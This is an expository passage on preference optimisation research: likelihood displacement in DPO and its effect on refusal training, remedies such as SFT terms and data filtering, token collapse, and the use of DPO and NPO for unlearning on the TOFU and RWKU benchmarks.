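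The two-entry example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which push the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors can change, the chosen token never loses probability. Its probability falls only when moving the hidden vector has a stronger, opposite effect. This proof counts against an explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who attributed displacement to a "squeezing" effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to answers that are already likely. In the simple model Ren and Sutherland analysed, the hidden vector is fixed, so the push on the chosen answer always makes up for the squeezing.

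Measurements from real models match this account only roughly. Razin and colleagues took the difference between the chosen and rejected token vectors and separated it into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger in all six cases. The most extreme case was "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the other part 0.16. Yet Gemma-2B had the smallest fall in the table for that pair, so the token vectors alone aren't enough to predict how bad displacement will be.

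### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For longer answers, the hidden vectors at each position matter too. If both answers contain the same token in a similar context, pushing that token down in the rejected answer also pushes it down in the chosen one. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

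S is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in an answer, and the dot is the inner product. The first term measures how strongly pushing against the rejected answer also affects the chosen one, and the second measures how strongly pushing towards the chosen answer helps it. A higher score predicts more displacement.

Suppose S is (3, 1) for the chosen answer. If S is (4, 1) for the rejected answer, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S for the rejected answer is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the pair is safer to train on. The formula simplifies the theorem it is based on by setting many coefficients to 1. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, so the simplification is rough and the score needs to be tested in experiments.

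They tested it on UltraFeedback with three models. They ranked 5,000 pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and in the groups with the lowest scores they gained probability. Two other measures of similarity didn't predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a measure that compared only the final hidden vectors.

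The score is sensitive to length, though. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected answer usually means a higher score. In the example, a rejected answer twice as long as the chosen one and pointing in the same direction would have S = (6, 2) and a score of 10. Pairs with high scores tended to have longer rejected answers. Length might explain part of the result, so a ranking by difference in length would have been a useful comparison. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues replaced the sums with averages over positions, which gives the longer answer in the example a score of zero.

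Other pairs in the dataset also affect how an answer's probability changes. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of answers with a similar meaning, and barely affected unrelated ones. With many pairs, the updates interfered with one another, which the researchers suggest as a possible cause of displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) follows a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, over a longer run. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell throughout, while that of the chosen answers rose slowly before falling, so a check early in training could miss displacement.

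Razin and colleagues show that training pairs can interfere with each other even when their labels don't contradict. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "No", while for another prompt "Sure" is chosen and "Yeah" is rejected. If the model gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Yeah" on the first prompt, training on the second usually lowers the probability of "No" on the first. So a dataset can cause displacement even if every pair in it looks harmless, and a score computed separately for each pair will miss some of the risk.

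### Repairing the refusal training

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop in refusals. The first adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen answer. The second replaces the pairs with "gold" ones, in which the chosen answer is always a refusal and the rejected answer always complies. Other models wrote these answers, and people labelled them. The third keeps only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

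| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, although the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability. The displaced probability must have gone mostly to other refusals. A developer therefore can't judge safety from the log-probability of the chosen answers.

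The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs (5% of 370), which is less than one batch, so a single pass would amount to one update instead of 12. Some of the benefit may have come from training less. The reported comparisons don't include a random sample of the same size, which would have settled this. But training less can't explain why refusals rose, and the filter did mostly select pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.

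Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusals dropped in both cases. The drop is less surprising for the compliant pairs, because the chosen answer in those pairs complies with an unsafe request.

The gold pairs are an exception to the rule that a model learns best from its own answers. Other models wrote them, but they clearly contrast refusing with complying, which most of the self-generated pairs did not. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gold runs used one-fifth the learning rate.

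Each remedy has a drawback. The SFT term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the log-probability of the chosen answer, but its strength needs tuning, and the best value was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Filtering takes one extra pass over the data to compute the scores and discards at least 85% of the pairs. Gold pairs need human labels. The experiment measured refusals only on unsafe prompts, so it does not show whether the repaired models became too cautious with harmless ones.

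### The same problem in mathematics

Displacement is riskier in mathematics than in chat. A chat prompt has many good answers, so a chosen answer can lose probability to another good one. A mathematics problem usually has only one correct result, and most other answers are wrong. The correct and incorrect solutions in a pair can also be very similar, with the problem set out in the same words, the same method and only one sum that differs.

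One of the highest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs for Llama-3-8B was a school maths problem about the price of two birdhouses. Both answers started by repeating the question. The chosen answer then worked out the correct price, $32. The rejected answer was about twice as long and got lost in unnecessary equations.

In early 2024, Pal and others linked displacement to pairs with small edit distances. Razin and colleagues confirmed that such pairs can cause it in controlled settings, and found edit distance uninformative only for more varied datasets. Pal and others proposed DPO-Positive, the DPOP of the three-answer example, as a remedy. It gives the chosen answer's log-probability extra weight whenever it falls below its starting value. With the weight doubled, a chosen answer with a log-ratio of −5 counts as −10. If the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −12 and beta is 0.1, the margin drops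 from 0.7 to 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A policy that reached the same 0.7 margin by raising the chosen answer's probability would still have a loss of 0.40.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead added an SFT term. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model, and had it write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Solutions with the correct final answer became chosen answers, and those with a wrong one became rejected answers. They trained on up to 60,000 pairs with the loss

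DPO loss − α × log π(chosen | x) / length of chosen

with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1. They then generated new solutions with the trained model and repeated the process. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
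| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after SFT on the chosen solutions | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

These scores are far below those of current models, but they are still useful for comparing methods. On GSM8K, the SFT term added 11 points to DPO's accuracy after one round. Running SFT first, as the original DPO procedure recommends, didn't have the same effect. The term has to be part of the loss while training lowers the probability of the rejected solutions.

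A rough calculation shows why a small term can make this much difference. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up with a strength of beta times the weight, or 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For a 200-token solution, the SFT term adds only 1/200 = 0.005. But DPO's push weakens as the margin grows while the SFT term's stays constant, so the SFT term is stronger once the margin passes about 3. It therefore matters most late in training, when displacement tends to set in.

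SFT alone has the opposite weakness. When Pang and colleagues trained only on correct solutions, the log-probability of incorrect ones rose almost as much, presumably because the two share so much text. DPO with the SFT term raised the log-probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

Displacement explains only part of DPO's poor results here. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions lost probability on GSM8K. They gained slightly on both MATH and ARC-Challenge, but accuracy improved only on ARC-Challenge, by 5 points. Pang and colleagues describe tuning alpha and beta for their method but mention no separate tuning for the DPO baseline. Lanchantin and colleagues later improved a newer model's mathematics using DPO without an SFT term, even offline. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when other models have written the training answers.

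### Collapse onto a single token

Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and uses the refusal experiment as its example. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and looks for divergence measures that could replace KL and prevent this.

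In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme form, in which the lost probability goes to a single token and the model repeats it endlessly. They trained Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of four answers about driving decisions. On 600 new lists, the model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the texts it generated were broken, mostly repetitions of "textt", a token the original model almost never used. Of the 17 models they tried, 14 collapsed in the same way.

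The cause resembles the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes". Training shifted the hidden vectors of chosen and rejected answers by nearly the same amount in the same direction. In four of the runs that collapsed, this shared shift lowered the average log-probability per token of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. The loss depends on this difference, so it did little to stop the shift. The shift also happened to raise one token's score far above the rest.

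Li and colleagues tested this explanation directly. Adding the shift to the hidden vectors of an untrained copy of the model made it repeat the same token, while random shifts of the same size did not. In the collapsed model, cancelling half of the shift's effect on the token scores cut the share of broken texts from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation between the shift and the collapse.

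Unlike ordinary DPO, however, the loss in these runs used the average log-probability per token instead of the sum over the whole answer, and had no reference model. To compare losses, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The third column shows the lead per token at which the gradient from a pair is almost zero, and the last shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

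| Loss | Length of run | Lead per token | Broken texts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Standard | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | Standard | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | Standard | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | Three times as long | 2.4 | 28% | 6% |
| DPO | Standard | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | Three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO didn't collapse, even in the longer run. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference, so the reference model wasn't what protected ordinary DPO. DPO's push fades to about 1% of its initial strength at a margin of 5. With a beta of 0.1, reaching that margin takes a lead of 50 in log-probability over the whole answer, or about 0.3 per token for this dataset's average answer of 182 tokens. The per-token loss, with a beta of 0.12, needs a lead that averages 5/0.12, or about 42, per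 token. If a team switches from sums to averages but keeps beta near 0.1, the push therefore lasts until the lead per token is more than a hundred times larger.

SimPO's low win rates are due in large part to these runs starting from a model without SFT. When Li and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, SimPO won 63% of comparisons after a standard run, but only 34% after a run three times as long.

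They also tested earlier remedies with the per-token loss on the driving data, using runs three times the standard length. With an SFT term, 71% of the lost probability still went to one rare token, and with DPO-Positive, 81% did. Penalising the shared shift directly cut the largest share to 20%, which went to an ordinary token. The SFT term did best on the generated texts, with 2% broken, compared with 6% to 12% for the new penalty and 24% for DPO-Positive. On UltraFeedback, the new penalty combined with an SFT term won 65% of comparisons, the SFT term alone 64%, and ordinary DPO 66% to 68%. So the penalty keeps most of the lost probability from going to one rare token, but for chat it offers little over a simple SFT term or a loss that stops pushing earlier.

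Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs most accurately tended to write the worst answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. The figure doesn't describe DPO alone, because the runs used different losses, mostly with a single random seed each. Still, a team comparing several preference losses could pick one of the worst by choosing the model with the highest ranking accuracy.

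## Forgetting fictitious authors: DPO as an unlearning baseline

In unlearning, lowering the probability of certain answers is the goal rather than a side effect. A developer may need to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model because a person has exercised their legal right to be forgotten, or because the text is copyrighted or teaches something dangerous. DPO has mostly scored badly as a baseline on TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. Its scores depend on which answer the researchers substituted for the fact, and on whether they wanted a model that declines to answer or one that behaves as if it had never learned it.

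### The TOFU benchmark

Retraining a large language model from scratch without the unwanted data (the forget set) would remove that data's influence completely, but it costs far too much. Unlearning methods instead change the existing model, usually to make it behave like the retrained one. With real data, nobody can normally check the result, because there is no retrained model to compare it with.

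TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), released in 2024, avoids this problem by using invented people. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so no model could have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a chat model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). They get a retrained model for comparison by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the chat model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

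The benchmark has two main scores. Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and the world in general. For each group, it uses the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a score based on the truth ratio (explained below). Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one low number pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.27.

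Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers with the same sentence structure but different facts. The truth ratio is

average probability of the five wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

where each probability is a geometric mean per token, so that long answers don't count as less likely just for being long. If a model gives the correct answer 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never heard of the author has little reason to favour any of the answers, so its ratio should be much closer to 1.

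The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 60% of one model's ratios lie below 0.7 and only 40% of the other's do, the gap at 0.7 is 20 percentage points. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

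A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used at most 300 questions per test, which gives roughly these values:

| Share of authors to forget | Questions in the test | Forget quality if the largest gap is 20 points | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 30 points |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 14 points |
| 10% | 300 | 0.00001 | 11 points |

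An unlearned model can therefore pass at 1% and fail at 10% even if it resembles the retrained model equally closely in both cases, so a pass at 1% is weak evidence that the two models are alike.

### Turning a fact into a preference pair

To use DPO for unlearning, researchers take a question from the forget set, make its true answer the rejected one, and add a refusal as the chosen one. With one of TOFU's questions, the pair looks like this:

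| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Can you tell me about the occupations of Ji-Yeon Park's parents? |
| Chosen answer | I don't know. |
| Rejected answer | Ji-Yeon Park's father was an occupational therapist, while her mother worked as a meteorologist. |

The refusal comes from a list of similar phrases rather than from the model itself. The reference model was fine-tuned on all 200 authors, so it has practically memorised the rejected answer. As in the cases Chen and colleagues studied, the loss can fall by half while the model still gives the true answer.

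The pairs contain nothing about what the model should remember, so researchers often add a second term:

total loss = DPO loss on the forget set − average log π(true answer | question) on the retain set

The added term, called the retain loss, is ordinary SFT on questions and answers about the authors the model should still know. Another option is to penalise the KL divergence from the reference model on the retain set. This partly restores the check on other answers that DPO lacks, but only for questions like those in the retain set.

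### A baseline called Preference Optimization

TOFU included its own baseline, Preference Optimization, which is easy to mistake for DPO. TOFU took the idea from DPO but found DPO's objective unstable, so it used supervised training instead. This training raises the probability of "I don't know" answers on the forget set and adds a retain loss. The resulting loss has no reference model or rejected answer. It does not directly lower the probability of the true answer, although that probability must fall if the refusal becomes very likely.

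Later researchers have compared their methods with this baseline under several names. *Simplicity Prevails* is one example: *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) lists it as IDK, for "I don't know". Others ran both the supervised method and DPO. They include Zhang and colleagues, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, a benchmark about famous people, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a toolkit that runs many unlearning methods on the same tests. *Replay What Matters* (2026) also lists the two separately. Their labels are:

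| Source | Supervised training on refusals | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | IDK+RT | DPO, DPO+RT, DPO+KL |
| Jin and colleagues | RT | DPO |
| Dorna and colleagues | IdkNLL | IdkDPO |
| *Replay What Matters* | PO | DPO |

RT stands for the retain loss in the first row and for "rejection tuning" in the second. Dorna and colleagues credit both of their versions to TOFU, which could suggest that the original benchmark included DPO scores. Methods labelled "DPO" can also differ in their data. Jin and colleagues used invented facts as the chosen answers instead of refusals.

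These names matter when someone copies a baseline score from an earlier paper into a new table. A PO or IDK score on TOFU usually comes from supervised training, so it can't show how DPO would have done. To compare two DPO scores, a reader also needs to know which chosen answers the researchers used and whether they added a retain loss.

### DPO on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues ran actual DPO on TOFU, with "I don't know" and similar phrases as the chosen answers. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and trained for ten passes over the forget set, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They tried DPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty on the retain set, and averaged the results over five runs.

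None of the three versions reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. The supervised refusal method and gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the true answers, also failed. Only versions of NPO, the researchers' own method, passed. At 1%, some of the baselines passed too, but this is less impressive because the test allows a large gap with 40 questions.

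The researchers plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, so a poor stopping point doesn't explain DPO's failure. The learning rate and beta may have hurt it, though. The learning rate matched TOFU's standard settings, which kept the comparison consistent, but it was ten times the default from the original DPO experiments. Zhang and colleagues also fixed beta at 0.1 because people commonly regard it as the best value, but that reputation comes from preference training, where the reference model hasn't memorised the rejected answers.

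In the sample answers, the model trained with DPO and a retain loss did poorly on questions it should still have been able to answer, a problem that forget quality doesn't measure. When asked who the first president of the United States was, it replied that it didn't know. The supervised refusal method, also with a retain loss, correctly named George Washington. When asked about Jaime Vasquez, a fictitious author it was supposed to remember, the DPO model described stories of isolation and paranoia but didn't name his genre, true crime.

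These single examples don't show how often each model refused, but Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with either DPO or the supervised method tend to claim ignorance of common knowledge. The training data are a likely cause. When the task is to forget 10% of the authors, all 400 training questions have nearly the same chosen answer. A model can fit them by learning to refuse questions in general, which is simpler than learning to refuse only when one of 20 names appears. The retain loss discourages refusals on questions about the other fictitious authors, but it includes no questions about presidents.

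A heavier retain loss might have helped. Zhang and colleagues divide the DPO loss by beta, so with beta at 0.1 it counts ten times as much relative to the retain loss as the standard form would. For NPO, they tried retain-loss weights from 0 to 5, and model utility rose with the weight. They describe no such search for DPO.

### Silence and ignorance

Whether DPO failed here depends on the purpose of unlearning. If a company only wants its model to stop giving out someone's details, a refusal is a good result, as long as the model doesn't also refuse harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that "I don't know" may be tolerable in that case, but they aim to imitate the retrained model, and a refusal doesn't do that.

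The retrained model has learned from 180 other biographies to answer questions about authors confidently and in full sentences, so it will probably make up an answer in the same style when asked about an author it has never seen. TOFU therefore gives its best scores to models that answer questions about forgotten authors as the retrained model does, even if that means inventing facts. For a real person, an invented biography could be worse than a refusal. But if a model answers questions about 180 obscure authors and refuses to answer them about 20 others, an observer can guess which 20 somebody asked to delete.

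Forget quality doesn't measure refusals, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to answers GPT-4 wrote in advance, not from text the model generates. Suppose DPO makes the first word of every full answer 1,000 times less likely, so the model almost always begins with "I don't know" instead. For a 20-token answer, the probability per token falls by about 29%. If the right and wrong answers open with the same word and have the same length, they all fall by this proportion, so the truth ratio doesn't change and forget quality is as bad as before training.

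That is arguably a strength of the test, since a model like this still contains the fact and might output it when given the first few words. Dorna and colleagues checked how well such measures detect knowledge by training 30 models on the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 without them. With a slightly modified truth ratio, a model trained on the facts scored higher than one trained without them in 95% of comparisons, the best result among 12 measures.

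DPO can also fail the test by forgetting too much. Suppose the true answer starts at a log-probability of −1 and the refusal at −21. With beta at 0.1, DPO keeps widening the gap between their log-ratios until it reaches about 50. The refusal can gain at most 21, because no log-probability can exceed zero, so the true answer must lose at least 29 and end at −30 or lower. If the retrained model, which never saw the true answer, gives it −25, the unlearned model makes it at least about 150 times less likely than the retrained model does. The DPO loss doesn't include the retrained model, so nothing in it stops training when the two models match. The p-value alone doesn't show whether a model has forgotten too little or too much.

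Some evidence suggests that DPO does better when the chosen answer is something other than a refusal. Before using TOFU, Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a small artificial problem, in which a classifier labelled examples 0 or 1, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. They used a coin flip as the chosen answer, which is closer to real ignorance than a refusal, and searched for the best learning rate and beta. DPO with a retain loss brought the KL divergence from the retrained model on the forget set down from 1.70 to less than 0.005, while supervised training on coin flips never got that low.

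The classifier had only 128 trainable parameters and two possible labels, so probability taken from one label had to go to the other, whereas in a language model it could go to many other answers. The experiment does show that the DPO loss can come close to imitating a retrained model when the chosen answers and settings suit the task, but NPO still balanced forgetting and retaining better.

### Invented facts about famous people

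Jin and colleagues tried a different chosen answer on a real language model. In their RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) task, the model must forget a famous person, such as the novelist Stephen King. The task provides neither the original training texts nor a retain set, so the researchers had the model write descriptions of the person to use as rejected answers, and deliberately false descriptions to use as chosen ones.

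The researchers tested forgetting with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts meant to elicit the facts. Other questions covered neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. After forgetting King, for example, a model shouldn't know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over 100 people whom they removed one at a time. The first two score columns show overlap with the correct answers, and the last shows accuracy on general trivia.

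| Training | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Neighbouring knowledge | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| DPO with false descriptions | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| Supervised training on refusals | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| DPO, training only a small add-on | 69.5 | 85.6 | 55.5 |

DPO and gradient ascent removed the same amount of knowledge about the target, so their side effects are easy to compare. DPO did far more damage to neighbouring knowledge and halved the trivia score, whereas gradient ascent left trivia almost unchanged. Neither had a retain loss, so its absence can't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues attribute it to the chosen answers, which rewarded the model for making things up about one person and led it to do the same on other subjects. This resembles the over-refusal on TOFU, except that fabrication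 spread instead of refusal.

The forgetting doesn't always spread to unrelated knowledge. On Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, DPO cut the score on facts to forget from 51.8 to 26.6 and left the trivia score at 15.1. But Phi-3 knew much less trivia to begin with, and its neighbouring knowledge still fell from 58.3 to 40.1. How researchers apply the update also matters a great deal. When they used LoRA to train only a small add-on to Llama 3, DPO did little harm but also removed little of the target knowledge.

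The refusal method has the best overall forgetting score among the trained models in the table, but this comes almost entirely from prompts that resemble its training data. Its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the model had learned not to answer questions about the person while keeping most of the facts. DPO with false descriptions lowered the two scores more evenly, to 38.5 and 46.3, because the false descriptions competed with the facts, which a refusal doesn't do.

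Forgetting many people at once was harder. In tests with 10 to 50 people, DPO couldn't complete the unlearning while preserving the model's other knowledge. Supervised training on refusals was more stable.

### Results with equal tuning

Dorna and colleagues reduced the risk of an undertuned baseline by giving each of eight methods 27 tuning trials. They used TOFU's 10% task and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They also paraphrased the questions so that a model couldn't do well just by recognising the training text.

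Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, all of which are better when higher. The forgetting score averages four measures of how little knowledge remains. The privacy score measures how well the model withstands membership inference, an attack that uses a model's confidence to work out whether a text was in its training data. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about forgotten authors aren't gibberish.

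| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Supervised training on refusals | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

DPO and supervised training have almost the same overall score, but in this test DPO forgets too much and supervised training too little. The target is the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.31. Supervised training reaches only 0.08, so much of the knowledge remains, while DPO goes well past the target to 0.56. Someone who mistook the supervised baseline for DPO would wrongly conclude that DPO hardly forgets anything.

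Overshooting probably also explains DPO's poor privacy score. If a model assigns the true answers a much lower probability than a model never trained on them would, an attacker can recognise the deleted texts by their unusually low probability. Dorna and colleagues give this explanation for another method that forgets too aggressively, and DPO's forgetting score suggests that it applies to DPO too.

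AltPO (alternate preference optimisation) keeps the preference-training approach but replaces the refusals with plausible alternative answers. Its scores are nearly identical to DPO's, and it overshoots slightly more, meaning that it makes the true answer too unlikely. The refusals therefore explain why DPO models say "I don't know" too often, but the overshoot seems to come from the loss and the way researchers tune it.

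The tuning probably encouraged overshooting. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using forgetting and utility but not privacy, because a developer in practice would have no retrained model to compare with. They always treated a higher forgetting score as better, even above the retrained model's 0.31.

The ranking also depends on the purpose of unlearning. Without the privacy score, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility is 0.70 for DPO and 0.47 for the retrained model. A developer who wanted to remove the facts and keep the rest of the model intact could reasonably call this DPO run a success. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking procedures give very different orders.

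DPO's utility of 0.95 also shows that the method doesn't always cause over-refusal. Utility includes questions about real authors and the world, so a model that often refused these questions would have scored lower. Other recent results are less favourable. *EvoMU* (2026) names DPO with refusals among the baselines that forgot too much on TOFU's 10% task and lost a lot of utility. The size of the side effects evidently depends on the model and settings, even when the benchmark and the kind of chosen answer are the same.

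TOFU is also limited because it tests models only through direct questions, as *K-Bench* (2026) points out. The paper adds that the other main benchmarks likewise count unlearning as successful once a single output channel stops revealing the information. Later tests, including brief retraining on the deleted data, have recovered supposedly forgotten information from models unlearned with DPO and similar methods.

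## Negative preference optimisation: dropping the chosen answer

To use DPO for unlearning, researchers have to invent a chosen answer. They have tried refusals and false facts, and both had side effects on other questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO), which leaves out the chosen answer and trains only on the answer the model should forget. They designed it to fix gradient ascent, an older method that also needs no chosen answer but tends to destroy the model.

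### Why gradient ascent destroys the model

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text. Gradient ascent tries to undo this by running the training backwards. It minimises

loss = average log π(true answer | question) over the forget set

which lowers the probability of every true answer. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so this loss has no lower bound and training never reaches a minimum.

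Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the model forgets an answer. For a token with probability p, it pushes the token's score down with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.01 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.99, and rises to 0.99 once that probability has dropped to 0.01.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the damage with the G-effect, the inner product of two gradients, one for the unlearning loss and one for the ordinary training loss on some set of data. A negative value means that an unlearning step makes the model worse on that data, which is the aim only for the forget set. They ran gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for about 60 steps to make it forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors. The G-effect fell from about zero to −350,000 on the forget set and followed a similar curve on the other data. The early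 layers changed most, which the researchers take as a sign that general knowledge was being distorted.

On the same 5% task, Zhang and colleagues saw model utility quickly drop to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then dropped too. They call this catastrophic collapse. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the collapsed model repeated the fragment "narr". Adding a retain loss helped only partly. The model named George Washington but then produced a string of words such as "narrator".

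Stopping training before the collapse is not a reliable fix, because the best stopping point varied from task to task with no clear pattern. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth of about 12 updates, but on the larger tasks gradient ascent failed even at its peak.

### From DPO to NPO

Zhang and colleagues deleted the chosen answer's term from DPO's margin, which has the same effect as fixing its log-ratio at zero. With y as the true answer to question x, this leaves

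NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

or, written another way,

NPO loss = (2/β) log( 1 + ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^β )

averaged over the forget set. Since the quantity inside the last logarithm is always above 1, the loss can't fall below zero. *CALIBURN* (2026), which describes a later unlearning method, presents NPO as a way to apply preference optimisation when there is no preferred answer.

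The gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

∇ NPO loss = W × ∇ log π(y | x), where W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The weight depends only on beta and the true answer's log-ratio:

| Log-ratio of the true answer | Weight, beta 0.01 | Weight, beta 0.1 | Weight, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| −20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | almost 0 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | almost 0 |

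With beta at 0.1, NPO's gradient starts with the same weight as gradient ascent, falls to about a quarter of that when the log-ratio reaches −20, and is close to zero by −50. As beta approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 at every log-ratio, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss also approaches the gradient ascent loss, apart from a constant that training can't change. Setting beta very low therefore removes the protection that NPO was meant to add. The researchers searched for the best beta in the two versions of their small classification experiment and chose 1 and 10, so the 0.1 they used for language models isn't a natural default.

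Without a chosen answer, the whole margin has to come from the true answer. In the earlier example of DPO with a memorised answer, the refusal could supply 21 of the required gap of 50. Under NPO, the true answer has to fall by the full 50 before the push fades as much. So if training runs long enough, NPO may make the true answer even less likely than DPO would. The scaling in the original comparison adds to this, because Zhang and colleagues multiplied the NPO loss by 2/β and the DPO loss by 1/β. At the start of training, NPO therefore pushed the true answer down twice as hard relative to the retain loss.

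### How quickly the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares how far the two methods move a model in t steps. With n examples to forget and a learning rate of η, the distances grow roughly as follows, where c is a constant:

- Gradient ascent: ηt / √n
- NPO: √n × log(1 + cηt / n)

Gradient ascent moves the model a distance proportional to the number of steps, while NPO moves it a distance proportional to the logarithm of that number. The researchers describe NPO's divergence as exponentially slower.

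To estimate the size of the difference, suppose as a simplification that each gradient ascent step lowers an answer's log-probability by 1, and each NPO step lowers it by the weight W, with beta at 0.1.

| Steps | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
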